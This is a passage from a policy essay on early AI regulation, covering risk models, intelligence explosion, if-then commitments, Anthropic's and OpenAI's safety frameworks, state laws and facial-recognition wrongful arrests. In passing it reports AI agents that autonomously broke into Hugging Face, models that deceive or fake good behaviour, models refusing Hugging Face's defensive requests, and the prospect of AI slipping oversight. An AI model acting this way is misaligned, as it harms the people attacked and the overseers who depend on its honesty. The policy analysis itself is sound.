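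The delays in the example are long because people learn slowly. Under its assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years would reduce it to about 3%. The example assumes that people learn this as time passes, however little they use the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed mostly for simplicity. This is a poor assumption for superintelligent AI, because 20 years without a disaster would be little evidence that it is safe if nobody had built it yet.

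By contrast, Gans assumes that harm comes to light only through use. In a simplified version of his model, a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year. A year of use would lose 0.2 on average, so a government that considered only that year would refuse it. But a year of full use would also show whether the technology was harmful. There is a 70% chance that it would prove safe and bring another 1 in the second year, so the two years together are worth 0.5 on average, and the government should adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

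This works only if the government can stop using the technology. If it had to continue after discovering the harm, full adoption would lose 0.4 over the two years, and a smaller trial would also lose. More generally, Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn through use makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder.

Each assumption suits some harms better than others. Companies can test a drug before selling it, but a social media algorithm may seem harmless in a small trial and change people's behaviour only once everyone uses it. Gans mainly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, where a society can survive its mistake and correct it. An existential catastrophe would leave no second period in which to use the lesson. His argument therefore supports letting people use many present systems, but it doesn't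 justify building a system that could end humanity to find out whether it does. Developers can still learn something about later systems by using weaker ones, as OpenAI did in July 2026, although that harmed Hugging Face.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. It recommends that a regulator limit how much developers can scale up a technology in each period, and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. In the paper's model, this policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what a company has learned or how much of the harm it ignores. A company that goes more slowly than the limit does not worsen the result, because it can still stop if bad news arrives. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy partway.

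Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how strict the limit should be, and they suggest it may be too early for any limit. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because such models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from developing them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The lack of significant harm is some evidence against the pause, but it does not show that the signatories were wrong to ask for one given what they knew in 2023, since a precaution can be justified even if the harm it guards against never happens.

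### If AI speeds up its own development

Both kinds of learning assume that people have time to use what they learn. Davidson (2023) argued in *The Danger of Runaway AI* that the danger could emerge very suddenly, especially if AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and that rules made in response might therefore come too late.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in detail. The co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, along with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems would do a growing share of the research into building better AI systems, which would then do the next round of research faster.

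Whether progress would accelerate depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of later research, progress accelerates. Otherwise, its pace holds steady or falls. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research which suggest that it would accelerate. If those estimates held and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half of full automation.

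Other constraints may well hinder an explosion in AI capabilities. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if they need proportionally more as the leading models grow, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, but think full automation of AI research within a few years is a serious possibility.

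An intelligence explosion would reduce q, most obviously by shortening the time between a warning and the danger. Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress had passed no new law. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as far in five months as it now does in about four years. People would also be less likely to notice a warning. If AI did most of the research, the people supervising it could lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. Outsiders might see nothing, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

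Late action would also become less effective, because some defences cannot speed up as much as the threats. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

Even a moderate chance of an intelligence explosion can make early action better than waiting. Suppose a timely warning has a 95% chance of arriving if AI progress stays steady. In the first example, the expected loss from waiting would then be about 0.5, which is less than the loss from acting early. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which the chance of a timely warning would be only 30%. The overall chance of a timely warning falls to 82%, and the expected loss from waiting rises to about 1.8, which is more than the loss from acting early.

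Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the effects could be milder. AI might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed them in general, which would give society more time. It could speed up safety research, and defenders in computer security might keep pace with attackers. Scientific experiments and supply chains would still take time. These are good reasons to doubt that q would fall close to zero, but it is harder to see how much faster development would make a timely warning more likely.

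### What a delay buys

How much slowing down reduces the risk from AI depends heavily on what researchers do with the extra time, as Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He considers a developer that would need 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. He puts the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI along the way at 75%. This and several other figures in the paper are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

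A regulator then promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. To meet the ceiling, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

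One way to act early is to do the safety research first. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, so starting development a year late lets it follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

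By contrast, a pause could increase the total risk if the developer used all its computing power to serve customers. Existing systems would still pose some risk each month they were in use, and the next system would be as dangerous as before when development resumed. In the earlier model's terms, r would be negative. Gan leaves out safety research done elsewhere and any laws governments might pass during the pause, so real pauses might be more useful. But his main point holds for any delay, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

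### Guesses about probability

The calculations so far have all used a made-up probability of catastrophe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such numbers mean anything, and they set out their full objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. No such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

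Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters said close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

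A good track record cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, reliably showing that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for their whole careers without anyone being able to prove it.

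These criticisms are mostly convincing, but it does not follow that governments should wait. A decision to wait also depends on a judgement about the danger, even if nobody writes the number down. Governments don't need an exact probability, either. They need to know whether it is above or below the level at which early action pays for itself, and that level depends heavily on how much the action costs. Using the same invented loss of 1,000 as before, and early measures that work perfectly, the break-even probabilities are:

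| Cost of early action | If a timely warning has a 50% chance | If a timely warning has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 20% | 97% |

For the cheapest measure, the AI experts' and skilled forecasters' medians are both well above the break-even level, so the case for acting doesn't depend on which group is right. For a measure that costs 1, both medians are high enough to justify acting early if a warning has a 50% chance of coming in time, but the skilled forecasters' median is too low if that chance is 90%. Neither median comes close to justifying a measure that costs 100. The unreliability of these probabilities is therefore a much stronger objection to an expensive restriction than to a cheap precaution.

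Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This claim is itself a prediction about something unprecedented, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

One political argument against early restrictions on AI does not depend on forecasting. It holds that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates of the risk. That standard is reasonable for a government that wants to ban something, but people who never agreed to live with a risk of extinction could reasonably ask AI developers to justify their estimates too.

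*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. An average of 1% could mean that everyone agrees on 1%, or that there is a 10% chance that the risk is 10% and a 90% chance that there is none. In the second case, research that could show whether the risk is 10% or zero would be very valuable, because nine times out of ten it would show governments that they don't need to act.

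### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying a probability by a loss can produce absurd results if the loss is large enough. Suppose someone counts all the people who might ever live and puts the loss from extinction at a billion times the cost of a precaution. The precaution would then be worth taking even if the danger had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. By the same logic, preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority.

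An argument for early action that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss can be used just as easily against early action. Restricting AI presumably has some tiny chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity from a pandemic. The stakes are equally vast on both sides, so the answer depends on which tiny probability is larger, and nobody can know that. A sensible rule is to distrust any argument that would be just as persuasive if the danger were a million times less likely.

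The case for early action on AI does not need arguments of this kind. The first example used a 1% chance and a loss 1,000 times the cost of acting, which is roughly how people think about insuring a house. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk of a catastrophe with billions of lives at stake would have drastic implications for policy, even without counting future generations. Their main objection is that nobody has good grounds for the 1% figure. Advocates of early action should therefore offer evidence that the danger is plausible, and describing a larger catastrophe is no substitute for that evidence.

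### When early action does harm

Even if the danger is real, early rules can entrench mistakes. A law may target the wrong feature of AI, as limits on training compute did when developers found other ways to improve their models. Companies then build their businesses around the law and officials build careers on enforcing it, so both have reasons to keep it. Governments can set a date for reviewing the rules, though a review helps only if someone is willing to admit that the original rule was wrong. Reviews have worked before, as when the US relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA within a few years and governments tightened the ozone treaty as the science improved.

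Rules can also discourage useful work before they take effect. Gans cites a study which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. Some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous, but others would probably have helped patients. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. If so, a long delay could lead to many deaths, which belong in c along with the money companies spend on following the rules.

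Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that delay matters less when growth is fast doesn't apply to cancer patients who would die during the delay, because they measure welfare for a single household that lives forever and can enjoy the benefits whenever they arrive. But a catastrophe would kill patients as well as everyone else, so the harm from delay counts most against long delays that add little safety, and is only a weak argument against a few months of useful safety research.

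Early action may also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every AI developer except one it favoured. Davidson proposes requiring frontier developers to have a government licence, which would spare smaller companies but give officials great influence over the few developers that needed one. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting openly released models would burden the people and companies that rely on them.

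These worries are justified, but leaving AI unregulated could concentrate power too. Chan and colleagues argue that if one company or state went through an intelligence explosion first, it might be able to outmanoeuvre the courts, rivals and other institutions that normally restrain it. An early rule could reduce this risk if it spread oversight among several bodies, but could increase it if it let a single agency decide who may build advanced AI.

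## Rules that take effect before a danger is proven

Lawmakers who act before a danger is proven may be wrong about it, so they have reason to prefer rules that do little harm if they are. They can make developers produce evidence, choose measures they can easily undo, or set triggers in advance, which are measurable conditions that oblige a developer or government to act once a model meets them. American states have mostly asked for evidence, while AI companies have experimented with triggers.

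### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules on AI, though not always a decisive one. But they think poor understanding is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because these rules help governments learn more.

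Their 15 goals for regulators are all process rules, and none depends on a view about which risks from AI are real.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Giving governments expertise and an overview | A national AI institute; a register of frontier models, including those that developers use only internally |
| Making developers keep records | Each model's intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
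| Letting others use the records | Publication, with unredacted copies for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
| Finding out what the records miss | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Casper and colleagues expect these rules, which mostly require paperwork, to change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. Companies therefore have some reason not to study their own risks too closely. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant, and a court can ask why it took fewer precautions than its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared had given its courts this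 role. The US had fully achieved only one of the 15 goals, which was to have a national institute.

Developers might object that such rules are burdensome or will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. They add that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people to want them, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. Both replies are reasonable, but a process rule can still be burdensome. If a company must wait for an outside assessor before releasing a model, the rule delays the release just as a substantive one would.

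These rules can also miss the evidence that matters. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power or cost to decide which models a developer must register, arguing that a badly set threshold would only mean unnecessary paperwork for some companies. But a threshold could also leave out a dangerous model, and officials who rely on the register may then not know it exists. Even when a worrying report arrives, disclosure rules cannot guarantee that anyone will have the power and the will to act on it.

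### How much evidence a strict rule needs

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demand for more proof. It is the article that Casper and colleagues criticised for undisclosed industry ties, and it appeared five days before California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence before any "highly committal" measures, because major laws based on a poor understanding could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

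Casper and colleagues found the plan too vague. One of its milestones was a taxonomy of AI risks, although a public database of such risks already existed. They feared that people could use vague requests for research as an excuse for delay. They asked readers to guess the sources of three unlabelled statements, which came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed the Californian bill. The exercise is clever but proves little, since people can ask for more evidence in much the same words whether or not they have good reason to.

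The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also supported more transparency, thought a registry of capable models might help, and wanted developers to report harmful incidents. Casper and colleagues conceded that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules.

They have since moved closer to Casper and colleagues. Five of the seventeen authors, including Bommasani, worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended several of the same disclosure measures. In July 2025, all seventeen and three others called on governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect good-faith outside researchers from legal action. They acknowledged that people have used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, and this time they listed their ties to industry.

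Casper and colleagues would let governments require independent risk assessments, while Bommasani and his co-authors would rather give companies incentives to evaluate their models before release. Neither group has explained how much evidence should be required to justify a strict rule. That question becomes urgent when disclosure reveals alarming but inconclusive evidence, and preset triggers are an attempt to answer it beforehand.

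### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments that require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop this approach in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a terrorist on making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer first chooses a "tripwire". He suggests the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. The developer may release a model with this ability only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from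 it. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot secure the model this well should not even keep it, which in practice means pausing development when a model gets close to the tripwire.

Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Researchers could give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are simpler, such as biology questions that are easier than advising someone on a weapon. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well has not necessarily crossed it.

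The approach appeals both to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and to people who never expect them. They can sign the same commitment because the sceptics think they will have to pay for little more than the tests. A government that adopted such a commitment could put off most of the burden of early action until a warning came, and would then have less to argue about.

Karnofsky thought triggers suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and wanted regulation to replace those promises. In the meantime, he suggested, companies could include an escape clause that would release them from their promises if a less careful competitor was close to overtaking them.

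### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company could keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

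The policy's preset trigger led Anthropic to act before anyone was hurt. In May 2025, the company activated its stricter safeguards, including software that screens requests and answers for content about dangerous weapons. It did this as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

But on 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version without the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Governments had acted slowly, and some safeguards planned for later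 models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Competition was another reason, and probably the most important. Anthropic argued in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Tan also assumes, in a model of a race, that rivals will deploy regardless of what a cautious developer does. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

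Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use, but the reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report. Meeting them is little evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to stop.

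Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. The old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

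Karnofsky led the work on the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists a voluntary pause as "not a core goal" of such policies, which he had hoped would become a minimum standard for regulation. His 2024 paper supports this, since it discussed escape clauses and called for regulation, but it also described developers as promising to delay their models if necessary. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also treats the change as the abandonment of earlier commitments.

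Another comment under Karnofsky's post argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. This criticism seems decisive. Anthropic could rewrite its policy as its models approached the threshold, so the trigger was never really preset. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

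*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that people might have written in 2020. One is an AI that appears to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done this, and developers did not pause. Perhaps people have become used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But the trigger may also have been poor, since a model can deceive researchers in an experiment and still be too weak to do much harm.

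### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework had a similar rule. According to Karnofsky, the version in force in 2024 allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was "high" or lower. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes the April 2025 update, in which a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

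In late July 2026, Platformer reported that safety experts saw the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached this level. The agents had found and exploited an unknown flaw without human help, but one successful attack does not show that a model could do the same to many well-defended systems. OpenAI did not reply when Platformer asked whether the model qualified.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it placed Astra at the Critical level, its first model to get that rating. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI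 limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

The release may not have broken the rule, which required OpenAI to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decided both when Astra had reached the Critical level and when the safeguards were good enough. It announced the rating at the end of its pauses, when the model was almost ready for release, so outsiders had little time to respond. The framework's influence on OpenAI is also hard to judge, because the break-in had already brought demands from Congress and state attorneys general.

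Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that each company's triggers apply only to its own models and that outsiders cannot see how it would respond to a crisis. The paper proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a range of possible emergencies. Each plan would describe what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would use. Organisations might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

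Such plans might have helped in July, when American models refused some of Hugging Face's requests for help with its defence. A bond would also make it more expensive for a company to ignore its own trigger. But somebody would still have to decide whether an ambiguous test result met that trigger. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people failed to invest enough to prevent a catastrophe when they did not know where the threshold was. The same could easily happen with AI, given how unsure Anthropic was about its own thresholds.

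### Measures that expire or wait unused

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. This makes the law less likely to become entrenched, because its supporters have to win the argument again. But lawmakers can turn temporary powers into permanent ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

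If an AI law had a sunset clause and no catastrophe happened before the expiry date, supporters could credit the law, while opponents could say the danger had never existed. The law might also expire just before much more capable models arrived. Lawmakers could instead tie the law's expiry to evidence, such as a record of correctly predicting how stronger models behave. Such a condition would be harder to draft than a date, and people would argue about whether the evidence was good enough.

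Governments could also build the capacity to pause AI development and leave it unused until they needed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty partly for this reason. They accept that the political will does not yet exist, but want a text ready for when it does. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

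Governments could do some of this work without stopping anyone's research. They could locate the chips, train inspectors and negotiate the treaty's text, then abandon the project if the danger proved unreal. The bans are a much bigger commitment. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the treaty would allow, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last for decades.

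They think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a useful pause would need international preparation. They also warn that a pause may become harder to verify as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. Preparing for a pause has risks even if the pause never happens, because inspections could reveal sensitive information, and a government that knew where every large group of chips was could use that knowledge against its critics.

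### From SB 1047 to the state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI bill that combined disclosure with much stricter rules. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, report incidents, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. The bill also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

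Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that the approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The academics he asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

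In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for developers above the $500 million threshold.

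SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. According to Williams and Freund, the company had published a separate framework to meet its legal duties, so its better-known policy remained voluntary.

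The July break-in revealed another gap. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. The law also covers models that use deception to get around their developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These limits help explain why Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. They are a serious weakness in a law that is supposed to provide evidence before a disaster.

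New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers were due to start registering in November 2026. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is closer to California's. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed SB 315, which covers incident reporting. Congress could still override the state laws.

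Neither California nor New York has set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. If a company reported that its model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the state could punish it for lying about the risk or, in California, for ignoring its own framework. But neither state's law lets officials order a pause.

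## The case for putting present harms to individuals first

The frontier AI laws of California and New York deal with catastrophes and do nothing for someone who goes to jail because facial recognition software misidentified them. Researchers who study harms like this have argued for years that lawmakers should address them first.

### The argument

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argues in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book, that existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical superintelligent ones because they are already hurting people. She argues that software does not have to be superintelligent to ruin or end someone's life, and that companies which say they fear extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools they fear. Strickland's *Why AI should move slow and fix things* recounts a 2016 talk in which Buolamwini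 showed that standard face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She calls people harmed by AI the "excoded", and in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) she includes among them several men whom police falsely arrested.

The best-known statement of this view was a reply to the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose authors objected within days. In their reply, which DAIR (2023) published, they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, naming the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products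 produce. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the paper, and Alex Hanna went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They called these the real threat of AI and dismissed its potential to wipe out humanity as imagined. Deborah Raji, who audited face-analysis products with Buolamwini, argued with colleagues in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people debating AI policy usually assume the products work, although many injuries happen because they don't.

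Together these writers make five claims: present harms are certain, the victims are owed justice now, the remedies are known, someone can be held responsible, and talk of future catastrophe suits the companies that cause the harm. Some want present harms to come first, while others mainly want lawmakers to stop leaving them out. Janet Haven, for instance, told US senators that dealing with today's harms was the best way to deal with future ones, according to Data & Society (2023), the research institute she directs.

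### Wrongful arrests

Researchers warned about face recognition before the first publicly known wrongful arrest linked to it. In 2016, *The Perpetual Line-Up*, by Clare Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown University, described how American police were using the technology with few rules and little testing for errors. Two years later, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

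Police in New Jersey wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019 after relying on facial recognition. His is the earliest case listed in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union. The public first learned of such an arrest in June 2020, when Robert Williams of Detroit came forward. Yu and Wessler count 14 people wrongly arrested this way. By September 2026, Garvie knew of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

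The mistakes tend to follow a pattern. The software searches a database for faces that resemble the suspect's, so an innocent person it picks out will usually look like the suspect. Police then show a witness that person's photograph among others that look less similar. The witness chooses the lookalike, which seems to confirm the match but mostly repeats the software's error. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to such line-ups.

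Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis spent about 17 months in jail after the victim of an assault picked him from a line-up. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, police had run a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The victim said he remembered the assault poorly and at first leaned towards another man, but he chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion and clothing.

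In other cases, an officer simply compared two photographs. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been.

Only sixteen cases are known from seven years, but the true number is probably higher. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to come to light, and the police had not told the court that they relied on face recognition. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says that some officers deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. Nobody can calculate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests unless both are recorded.

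People wrongly arrested after facial recognition errors have won redress slowly, one case at a time. A sheriff in Louisiana agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Under Robert Williams's 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. Fortune (2024) reported that they must also review their cases from 2017 to 2023.

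In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, was working in Nebraska when someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Kentucky. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the images in the case suggest he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. The ruling only lets Osorio's suit proceed, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

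### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused about 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. From 2013, the office used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score and counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials examined the high-scoring applications. They often demanded years of benefits back over a small error, and many families lost their homes or jobs.

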